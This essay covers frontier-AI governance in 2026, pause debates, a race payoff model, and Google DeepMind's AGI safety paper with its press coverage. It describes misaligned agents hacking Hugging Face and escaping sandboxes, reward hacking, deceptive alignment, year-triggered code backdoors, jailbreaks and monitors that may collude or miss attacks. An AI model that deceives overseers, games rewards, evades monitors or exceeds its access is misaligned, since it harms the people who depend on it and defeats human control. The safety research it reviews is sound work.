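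A voluntary authority could still be useful. If it trained auditors and worked out how to report incidents, Congress would have tested practices to write into law. OpenAI presents it this way, and Lehane says that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. Steele's (2026) Roosevelt Institute article, *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, draws on the history of finance and would similarly limit self-regulatory bodies to a narrow role under public oversight. The risk is that politicians will treat the authority as a reason to do nothing more. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public worry.

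The plan was also much smaller than in early 2025, when Hassabis wanted an international laboratory, inspectors and a body like the UN. His July essay kept part of the inspectors' work, the testing of models, and gave it to the United States. Instead of a treaty, he used access to the American market, since foreign companies would eventually have to pass the tests to sell there. Kahn compares this with drug safety, where many countries' regulators rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. Hassabis hopes other governments will then agree on shared standards.

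That could work for commercial models, though Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would readily accept standards from an American body that AI companies fund. It would not cover a model that a government built for its own army, because it would only restrict what may be sold. By December, the US government had not agreed to supervise the body, although starting with one country was supposed to be quicker than negotiating with many.

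Others had begun to ask for something stricter. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan that circulated in November, still lists "no referee" among the main problems with American AI policy. Federal agencies and national laboratories would set hazard levels for AI within six months, each level with its own required safeguards, much as they already do for nuclear sites. Independent examiners would work inside the companies during development. Such examiners could have seen Heron months before 2 May, but only if Congress or the White House had given them the right to be there.

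## Statements on slowing down or pausing

In his July essay, Hassabis doesn't say what would trigger a coordinated slowdown, but interviewers have asked him directly whether he would stop. News reports tend to describe his answers as either for or against a pause, but "pause" can mean several things, and a person can reasonably support one and oppose the others.

### Four kinds of restraint

A company could stop work on more capable models whatever its rivals did, or on the condition that they all stopped too. It could continue its research but release models more slowly. Or it could go at full speed until it saw a danger sign it had named in advance, and then stop.

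Hassabis has consistently rejected stopping alone. In 2023 he refused to sign an open letter, signed by Bengio, that called for a six-month pause. He later said that only the signers would have stopped, and that nobody could have monitored the others, including developers in China. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, and by the end a hobbyist might have the power of a data centre at home. That is a fair objection to a long halt that doesn't restrict chipmaking. But chips don't improve much in six months, and the objection hardly applies to slower releases.

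In 2025 Steven Levy of WIRED asked Hassabis about pausing. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* reports his answer under the headline claim that today's systems "don't warrant a pause", but the words it quotes from him are narrower: "I don't think today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk." If that was his reason for carrying on, a more dangerous system would be a reason to stop. This comes close to a promise to stop at a sign of danger, but he didn't name the sign, so nobody can say whether, for example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came close to meeting his threshold.

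At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. *Hassabis on the future of AI* reproduces his reply, "I think so." But he set a harder condition than Chang had. She had asked about companies, and he said that a pause by one nation, or even the whole West, would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". He then added "at least on some kind of minimum standards", which is a much easier condition to meet, because governments that would never agree to halt AI development might still agree on a few tests. It is not clear whether he would require a worldwide agreement to pause or only an agreement on minimum standards.

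In his session with Amodei at the same meeting, Hassabis asked only for a slightly slower pace, again with coordination. Amodei said he would like to slow down too but could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the problem would reduce to "competition between me and Demis", which he was very confident they could work out.

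### The call to pace the frontier

By June, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. Legg and Dragan signed it, as did Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not call for one.

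In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the companies were nonetheless asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

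On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now considered models a "gold mine" for that research and believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

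He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

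Amodei wanted to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though without halting training. Reports often describe this as a call to slow releases. Constantin, for example, describes it as slowing, but not pausing, frontier model releases. The difference between slowing releases and slowing improvement matters because a company can release nothing for a year and still use each new model to build a better one. *demis hassabis on the new coming age* quotes a comment by Eli Tyre that raises the same problem about Hassabis's July essay.

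Altman and Musk said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis joined them within a day, writing on X that the "direction is correct", though the details needed refining, as reported in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That remark supports Amodei's aim without specifying which of the three steps Google should take. Legg was less enthusiastic a few days later. He told the Financial Times that the call was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", which does not commit him to supporting it.

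The table puts each statement with the kind of restraint it most resembles.

| Date | Speaker | Nearest kind of restraint | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hassabis, to WIRED | Stopping at a danger sign | The sign |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, to Bloomberg | Stopping if everyone stops | Who must agree, and to what |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, beside Amodei | Stopping if everyone stops, though he asked only to slow down | A plan for coordination |
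| July 2026 | Legg, Dragan and Sekhon | Stopping if everyone stops, though they asked only for the means to slow down | A decision to use those means |
| September 2026 | Hassabis, on Amodei's call | Releasing more slowly | What Google would do |
| September 2026 | Legg, on Amodei's call | Releasing more slowly | A view on whether to do it |

### The race as a game

Hassabis's reason for not stopping alone is the prisoners' dilemma he described at Stanford. For example, suppose Google and one rival each have a new model ready, and each can release it now or test it for three more months. The scores below are invented. They rate each outcome for a company by its own standards, counting money, influence over AI and the risk of an accident. Google's score comes first.

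| | Rival delays | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Google delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Google releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival delays, Google gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing. If the rival releases, Google gets 0 by delaying and 1 by releasing. Google therefore does better to release whatever the rival does, and the rival can reason the same way. Both release and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed. Promising each other to delay does not help, since each gains by breaking the promise.

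Being able to detect a breach does help. Suppose the two companies agree to delay, and each has a probability *p* of noticing the other's preparations early enough to release at the same time. A company that cheats gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, which averages 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so keeping it is the better choice once *p* is above one third, and inspectors would not have to catch every breach. But a company that expects the other to cheat still does better by cheating too, so detection can sustain an agreement without creating one. Amodei's embedded evaluators would raise *p*, and he calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

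Companies also release models repeatedly, so a company that has been cheated can refuse to wait next time. With these scores, if cheating once ends all cooperation, a company loses more than it gains by cheating as long as the chance of another round is above one third. But this chance may fall as AGI approaches. A company that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to worry about its reputation afterwards. That is also when Hassabis wants the companies to work together, so his plan depends more on inspection than on good relations between chief executives.

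The size of the lead at stake also matters. Suppose the rival is too far behind to overtake Google in three months. Google would then keep most of its influence if it delayed alone, so its 0 might become a 2. It would also gain less by releasing first, because it is already ahead, so its 4 might become 2.5. Google should then delay, because it scores higher by doing so whether the rival delays (3 against 2.5) or releases (2 against 1).

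### Which releases the argument excuses

The race argument therefore excuses a release only when waiting would reduce the company's influence and that influence matters more than what the extra testing would find. It doesn't apply to a company with a comfortable lead, and it is weak for a small, cheap model well behind the frontier or for a delay of a few days. It also cannot excuse skipping a precaution that takes no time, such as publishing test results that already exist.

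Arguing against slowing down is harder for a company that has fallen behind, as Google seems to have done by August 2026. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) used the phrase in its title to explain the laboratory's change of leadership. A trailing company can't say that its delay would hand the lead to someone less careful, because someone else already has the lead. It can still say that it would lose influence, but then it has to show that influence depends on rank.

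Amodei's account suggests that it often doesn't. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) points out that this can work from second place, as Amodei admits. Amodei also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Yet Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes Anthropic as winning. If both are right, a developer can accept some delay without dropping out of the race, though the evidence for Anthropic's sacrifices comes from Amodei himself.

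The payoff table leaves out everyone outside the two companies. If a bad release loses Google one point and the public fifty, releasing may still be Google's best choice in the game. Two factories that pollute a river because each fears the other would undercut it are also in a prisoners' dilemma. Most people would still find the pollution unacceptable and conclude that the factories need a law. Hassabis draws the same conclusion about AI when he asks for regulation. But he also told Axios in February 2025 that powerful agents "are going to be built" because they will be more useful, as if this did not depend partly on him. Karpf rejects this way of thinking, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation shapes what companies find profitable.

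### Whether the offer is cheap

Robert Wright, whose newsletter reported the Bloomberg exchange, noticed that AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis for it online. Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. A person who offers to stop if everyone else does won't have to stop if the others refuse, so he gives up nothing by offering unless he also works to persuade them.

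Hassabis did some of that work in his briefings before the July proposal, and Google did some by helping to plan the shared standards authority. If Google had expected never to be held to its offer, it would have had little reason to help build a body that might one day coordinate a slowdown. Legg, Dragan and Sekhon also signed a request for pacing tools two months before Amodei made his call. Wright's criticism was reasonable in January but is less fair to what Hassabis did afterwards.

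Most of this effort was directed at American companies and Western governments, but the condition Hassabis set at Davos covered the whole world. China is the hardest part of that condition to meet. The closest he has come to addressing it in public is supporting Burnham's plan to seek agreement at the G20, which includes China. Google also passed up an easier chance to show its willingness when it stayed off the published lists of Paris Call signers. In August, Pichai had told staff to accelerate, and several new Gemini models followed in the autumn.

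The companies' positions in the race affect how credible their leaders' statements are. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic, and Karpf notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Google had more to lose from staying in its current position, which makes Hassabis's quick endorsement a little more credible. But a slowdown that mainly held back the leading companies would give Google time to catch up.

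Hassabis could not simply have phoned Altman and Amodei and agreed on a delay. Amodei says that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Google could still make a specific public offer, subject to the government's approval. For example, it could offer to hold its next frontier model for 60 days if two named rivals did the same and outside evaluators confirmed it. It could also give evaluators access without waiting for anyone else, as Anthropic did. Mowshowitz's 2 December review of the state of pacing has a section on Anthropic's voluntary steps and another on OpenAI's wish to pace, but none on Google.

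## What the April 2025 technical safety paper says

The extra time that Amodei wants would help only if safety researchers had useful work to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's fullest account of such work. Most of the people who lead the company's work on safety, security and governance are co-authors, including Legg, Dragan, Dafoe and Flynn. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) summarised the paper for the public on 2 April in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*.

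### Severe harm from a very capable system

Developers can release most new technologies in stages, watch for problems and fix them. Shah and colleagues accept this approach for most of AI's risks, but not for severe harm, by which they mean an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Developers have to decide how to prevent such an incident before one happens. Shah and colleagues compare the problem with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that an atom bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

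*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doesn't set an exact threshold for severe harm. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly qualifies, but a crash by a self-driving car doesn't, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. The paper leaves the cases in between for society to judge.

Acting early is also risky, because people who prepare for a danger before they understand it may build the wrong protections. The paper calls this the evidence dilemma. It addresses dangers that could come from foreseeable abilities and postpones the rest until there is more evidence.

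The paper addresses "Exceptional AGI", a system that would match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dragan and colleagues describe a weaker system in the company's public summary, where they use the ordinary, lower bar for AGI. The paper covers AI that speeds up the development of its successors by doing research much as people do. It leaves for later models that edit their own weights, superintelligence, and "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it reasons and learns during use.

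### Five assumptions

| Assumption | Main evidence in the paper | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep improving AI within the current paradigm, through learning and search with more computing power and data | Computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year and could keep growing until 2030 | If progress stalls, the severe risks shrink. If a new paradigm takes over, much of the plan no longer fits |
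| AI has no human ceiling | The best chess program had a rating of 3643, against 2882 for the best human ever | People could check AI's work with less help |
| Timelines are uncertain, and 2030 is plausible | Forecasts disagree widely and have a poor record | If AGI were certainly far off, slower and deeper research would be a better investment |
| Progress may accelerate | Some economic models and surveys of AI researchers | Developers would have more time to react |
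| Progress is approximately continuous | Large jumps in general ability have been rare | Tests of today's models would reveal little about tomorrow's |

Errors in the paper's assumptions about the paradigm or continuity would be more dangerous than errors about the human ceiling, timelines or acceleration, which would mostly make safety work easier.

The case for acceleration uses a simple growth model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort spent improving it. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *I*^λ / *A*^β, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *I* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves.

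Shah and colleagues cite estimates of the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. The estimate for chess software is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too close to 1 to settle the question. Median estimates for other fields are above 1, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The model may overestimate growth because it ignores experiments, which need chips as well as ideas. It may also underestimate growth, because the number of chips would probably rise. Shah and colleagues call acceleration plausible, and this evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

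The paper assumes approximate continuity, meaning that AI's general ability rises fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast. If AI researchers did ten years' work in one year, capabilities could leap within that year without breaking the assumption. The paper also allows for some sudden gains, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general.

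Their evidence for continuity is fairly good. They cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point using a twentieth of its computing power. Single tasks are less predictable, but the authors found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. The two they describe involved at least about a tenfold increase in training computation. They concede that someone outside the company could discover a technique that suddenly makes a model already on sale much more capable.

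If the continuity assumption is false and ability can jump suddenly, a passed test is no longer much evidence about the next model. Evaluators plan to raise the alarm before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but a jump could take a model past both the alarm threshold and the dangerous level between tests. Dangers that the paper leaves for later could arrive without the early signs it relies on. An older, trusted model could not supervise a new one that was far more capable. Limits on what an agent can access would still help, but only if somebody had already built them for a much stronger system. The paper says that preparing for completely unpredictable jumps would take too many resources, and it offers no alternative plan.

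### Four sources of harm

The paper sorts risks by what a developer would have to do about them. In misuse, a person is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets an AI's help to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI itself knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Dragan and colleagues give the mild example of an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats other people already have.

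A mistake is harm the AI did not know it would cause. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. People might gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI until humanity lost control. The areas can overlap, as when a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

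"Knowingly" here covers any cause that lies in the model or its training, including a bias that the model cannot put into words. If an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the joke counts as a mistake because the cause lies outside the AI. This definition gives researchers some hope, because everything they would need to detect misalignment is in principle in the model.

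*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers technical measures only for misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards in those cases, so ordinary engineering, such as thorough testing and release in stages, should make severe harm very unlikely. It gives two possible exceptions. An AI scientist might invent something terrible without realising it, and armed forces might deploy an unreliable system because their rivals were about to do the same. Google now sells AI to armed forces, so the second exception is more relevant to its own business than the decision to leave out mistakes suggests.

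The paper leaves out structural risks because they usually call for new norms or institutions, which no developer can create alone. These risks include growing inequality and people losing their sense of achievement as AI takes over their work. They are close to what Hassabis means when he says society is not ready, so the company's main technical plan does not address his most public worry.

### Blocking misuse

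If the danger is that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, specialists work out how such an attack would go and how capable a model would have to be to make a serious difference. They then need a test for that level of ability. Asking volunteers to build the weapon would be unethical, so evaluators have to use substitutes, such as an exam on how to synthesise a pathogen, and a good score is only indirect evidence that the model has reached that level.

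A poor score can also understate a model's abilities. Researchers raised one model's score on a cybersecurity test up to 20-fold with techniques such as giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. Evaluators therefore need to try hard to bring out what a model can do, as a determined attacker would. Shah and colleagues say it is an open question how much effort is enough.

If the model stays below the threshold, the authors see no need for extra protection. Above it, they would combine several measures. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the refusals. The authors think it may be impossible to train a model to resist all of them. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers hard to fool, yet someone who can see a classifier's inner workings can still fool it easily.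 Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would be better, but researchers disagree about whether any existing method actually removes it.

Monitors add another layer of defence. Those that need the least computation read signals inside the model as it works and pass doubtful conversations to a larger model or a person. Two monitors that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were unrelated, but still one in ten if the same attacks fooled both. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says the failures of different methods will probably be only partly independent, so the combined miss rate would fall between those two figures.

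A developer could ask for identification and a stated purpose before letting someone use a model with dangerous biological knowledge, then monitor whether the use matches the purpose. These checks wouldn't stop someone who stole the weights, and the thief could retrain the model until it stopped refusing requests. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" therefore recommends that only employees who need the weights have access to them, only for as long as they need it, and that the weights ideally stay encrypted even while the model runs. It also suggests using AI to protect likely targets, for example by helping power companies patch their software.

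A separate team then attacks all these protections, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work, to make up for the much greater effort that real attackers may put in. Google DeepMind already applies this approach through its Frontier Safety Framework, so the discussion of misuse is the most practical part of the paper. The approach's success depends partly on other companies, according to the paper, because an attacker who faces strong safeguards at Google can go to a developer that has none.

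### How a model could become misaligned

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces misalignment to two causes. Specification gaming, which includes reward hacking, comes from faulty rewards or training data. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model learns a goal that fits its training data but produces unintended behaviour in new situations.

One of the paper's examples combines the two. An AI writes software and earns a reward whenever programmers accept its changes. It might learn to write good code or just to get changes accepted, and these can look much the same in training. Later, the programmers trust it and check its work less. A model that had learned only to get changes accepted could then slip in a flaw that lets it approve its own work.

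The paper treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying risk. In this scenario, a model has a long-term aim that it knows its developers do not want, and it behaves well under observation while working to take control away from them. The paper describes specification gaming as very common and expects models to become able to plan as they improve. It is much less sure that training would produce a harmful long-term aim, and rates this from "very unlikely" to "plausible" depending on the circumstances. The researchers had not yet seen it happen.

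### Amplified oversight and a small debate

Training rewards can only be as good as the judgment behind them, and people cannot judge work they don't understand. Dragan and colleagues recall that even Go experts did not at first see how good AlphaGo's Move 37 was. Amplified oversight uses AI to help people judge such work. It aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to think about it.

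The authors plan to concentrate on debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. They give the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Suppose a company has asked an AI to write one under which a supplier pays a penalty for every late delivery:

1. The first copy says that the contract does this.
2. The second copy points to a line on page 2,140 that cancels the penalty if the supplier gives a day's notice.
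3. The first copy answers that a line on page 88 limits such notices to strikes and floods.
4. The second copy replies that the line on page 88 applies only to the first year.
5. The lawyer who is judging reads the two lines, agrees, and gives the second copy the win.

Training then makes the winning behaviour more likely. The lawyer has read two lines out of thousands of pages. If each claim allowed ten objections and a debate lasted five rounds, there would be 100,000 possible debates, and the lawyer would hear only one. The other possible debates still matter because a dishonest debater has to expect its opponent to choose the objection most likely to expose it. In the corresponding mathematical theory, assuming perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

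Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. According to the paper, researchers do not yet know whether it is. A dishonest debater could break a false claim into 1,000 smaller claims, exactly one of them false, without either side knowing which one. An honest opponent who picked one to attack would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

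*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), published two months later, offers a partial remedy. One debater still breaks up the claim, but the other only has to estimate how likely each piece is to be true. In the example, the second debater could give every piece a 99.9% chance. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole claim only about a 37% chance, so the honest side can express doubt without finding the false piece. The first debater must then pick a piece and argue that its probability is too high or too low. This strengthens the theoretical case for debate, though the new method also has limitations.

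Theorists have also worked on a version of debate with cross-examination. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a form in which one AI reports how likely each next step of a long calculation is, and the other can accept the figure or challenge it. The judge examines only the challenged step, and so can oversee a calculation too long to do alone. The judge still has to be right about that step, and people have known weaknesses, possibly including a preference for longer answers.

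The experiments are less encouraging than the theory. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In a later one, debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 took their place. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate and raised accuracy by about 4%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up several experiments in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Beating such an adviser is a weak test, because the adviser often misleads the judge by obscuring the relevant evidence. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a weak AI judge answering without help, which is a harder test, and found no significant improvement when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

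None of these experiments tests a person judging a debater far more capable than they are in every way. Researchers approximate that gap by hiding a text from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge, but neither fully reproduces it. Debate is still a reasonable method to study, but the evidence does not yet show that it would work for overseeing AGI.

### Rare failures, doubt and looking inside

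Good oversight of ordinary cases can miss a model that misbehaves only in unusual ones. Shah and colleagues describe a test in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The model kept inserting the flaws after standard safety training.

In robust training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on those. But a deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of a huge number that nobody knows how to factor. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes altering the model's internal activity as if it had seen the signal, and training it to behave well in that state. The paper warns that these alterations need limits, or they could make the model believe its developer really wants the bad action.

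Running a full debate on every decision would take too much computation, so an AI judge that uses less would handle most decisions. If an agent takes a million actions a day and the judge clears 99% of them, 10,000 are left for closer study. This works only if the judge flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. Language models' estimates of their own uncertainty are unreliable, and a misaligned model might choose actions that look routine. Better uncertainty estimates would also help robust training by identifying which new examples would improve a model most.

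Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a concept, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. Probes take very little compute, but they find correlations, and the model may not use the pattern a probe detects. More ambitious methods aim to list all the concepts in a model or reconstruct its algorithms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes catching a model that only pretends to be aligned as a goal for these methods, but says interpretability is "very far" from giving the necessary confidence.

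### MONA and other safer designs

Some designs make bad behaviour less likely even when overseers cannot recognise it. Developers can build agents that ask before they do anything irreversible, or keep a model's written reasoning easy for people to follow. The authors also suggest removing stories of AI doom from training data, in case models imitate them. Each choice may make a model somewhat less useful, and the authors want researchers to measure by how much.

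The method with the most evidence is MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), introduced in the January 2025 paper *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with all the rewards that follow from it, so a model can learn plans that nobody intended. MONA gives each step only its immediate reward plus a score for how useful an overseer expects it to be later.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes. With careful tests it has a 60% chance of passing, and with trivial tests 100%, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the result of the second step does not affect the reward for the first. If the overseer rates careful tests 0.8 for usefulness and trivial ones 0.2, training favours careful tests. The overseer only has to see that trivial tests don't look very useful, and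 doesn't have to notice the cheat.

The drawback is that the agent cannot learn a brilliant long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps. It can also still cheat within one step, for example by writing a test that only looks thorough. According to *MONA*, developers exchange cheating over many steps for cheating in a single step, which is easier to deal with. Dragan and colleagues call *MONA* the first demonstration that short-term optimisation makes language models safer.

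### If training fails

The authors expect these measures to leave some gaps, so their second line of defence is designed for a model that may still be misaligned. They would treat it like an untrusted employee, with limited access and constant monitoring. They expected AI systems to escape from ordinary sandboxes eventually, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that Google has since developed this second line of defence further, in a plan that allows for the possibility that researchers may never fully solve alignment.

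Safeguards against a misaligned model cannot fully replace alignment. An aligned model would try its best to align its successor, and the paper's approach depends on this if AI ever takes over most safety research. A misaligned model under these safeguards might do no obvious damage and still do that research badly, in ways people would find hard to detect.

### Putting the parts into a safety case

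A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If Google wanted to let a model write software for a power company, for example, the simplest argument would be that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. This is called an inability argument. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says that inability arguments suited the models of early 2025 but might soon stop applying. Since then, AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, so it is already hard to argue that some developers' models could not cause severe harm by hacking.

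Once a model is capable enough to cause harm, the argument that it is safe has to be about control. Google would need to show that refusals, vetting and monitors stop outsiders from misusing the model, and that monitors and access limits would stop the model itself from causing harm. The evidence comes from a team that takes over the model, makes it try to cause harm and records how often it succeeds. Amplified oversight, uncertainty estimates and interpretability can improve the monitors.

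The argument holds only if its assumptions do. For example, a monitor that is itself a misaligned AI might ignore what the other model does, so developers could use a weaker model that they trust, or check that the monitor flags bad actions they have planted. Other teams try to show that such assumptions are false. In one exercise, researchers hid an aim in a model. Several groups of auditors found it, but the group without access to the training data did not. Outside evaluators who get only ordinary access to a model could have the same trouble.

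Successful alignment training currently adds little to a safety case, because nobody can reliably measure how misaligned a model is. It is also hard to collect evidence that MONA worked, because it helps most where overseers would not have noticed anything wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes possible future arguments based on what training rewards, or on a full understanding of a model's workings, but calls them speculative.

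### A solution, a plan or a research agenda

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" describes itself as "a roadmap rather than a solution" and, among its limitations, describes the approach as a research agenda. It comes closest to a plan on misuse, where the company already applies much of the approach. On misalignment, it sets priorities, above all debate, but gives no deadlines or budget.

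*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls technical work "only half of the picture" and says governance is at least as important. It sets aside slower research that might give firmer guarantees, such as mathematical proofs about what a system will do. It acknowledges having no accepted way to turn the results of a team's attacks into an estimate of overall risk. It also leaves open what should take over when a monitor stops an agent in the middle of a job that cannot safely stop, such as steering a vehicle or, one day, a company, and whether people can effectively oversee a superhuman system at all. It says the truth could lie anywhere between current methods being largely enough and the task being impossible. Shah told Wiblin in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* that he leans towards the hopeful end.

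These gaps matter more because the paper aims for an "anytime" approach, which a company could put in place quickly if AGI came soon. A company can install monitors and access limits at short notice, but not a debate method that researchers have not finished. Hassabis's October forecast leaves Google little time to close the most important gaps. The paper explains how to build a safety case for a model that may be misaligned, but it sets no rule for what Google should do if nobody can build one.

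## How the press reported the April 2025 paper

Most people outside the field who heard of the 145-page technical paper will have learned about it from news reports, or from two posts the company published the same week, rather than by reading it. Some reporters made the paper sound more certain and more frightening than it is, while the company's posts left out most of its frightening parts.

### Four news reports

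Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) appeared on 2 April, the day Google DeepMind released the paper, and drew on an interview with Legg. He rejected the ideas that "you just need to do X and you will be fine" and that "there's nothing you can do". He also said AGI "can and should be regulated", and complained that safety had "become a bad word in a certain political sphere". Two months earlier, Google's chief executive, Pichai, had said at the Paris summit that the biggest risk "could be missing out".

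SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025) followed on 3 April. Nolan's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025), in Fortune, came out a day later and had the most alarming headline of the four. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* gave the most technical detail and was the only one to cover the paper's argument that developers could keep scaling up. According to the paper, the world might have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, by 2030. The paper estimated that the largest training runs could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and said companies might pay because wages make up over half of the world's GDP.

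| Report | Message of the headline | Treatment of 2030 | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | It is time to prepare | AGI "could plausibly arrive" | A starting point, not instructions |
| SiliconANGLE | Google has a safety framework | None; AGI may be "a few years away" | None |
| Nolan, for Fortune | AGI by 2030, and a threat to humanity's existence | A prediction in the headline, "plausibly" in the text | Uncertain timing; outside critics |
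| The Decoder | AGI might come by 2030, and Google is planning for it | A possible date with "significant uncertainty" | Focus on two of four risks; AI is hard to evaluate |

None of the four mentioned the paper's assumption that progress will be roughly continuous, although much of the company's approach depends on it.

Two of the reports also blurred the difference between misalignment and mistakes. Nolan described mistakes as "unexpected failures due to design or training flaws", but the paper counts harm from flawed training as misalignment. Axios defined misalignment as any action the programmers did not intend, which would cover most mistakes too. The difference matters because the paper proposes a large research programme for misalignment and leaves mistakes to ordinary engineering.

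### "By 2030"

Shah and colleagues write that they are "highly uncertain" about timing but "find it plausible" that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030. Nolan kept the word "plausibly" in her first sentence and quoted their uncertainty further down, but the headline presented their statement as a prediction. The headline of NewsX's *Can AI Destroy Human Existence* also said that Google predicted human-like intelligence by 2030.

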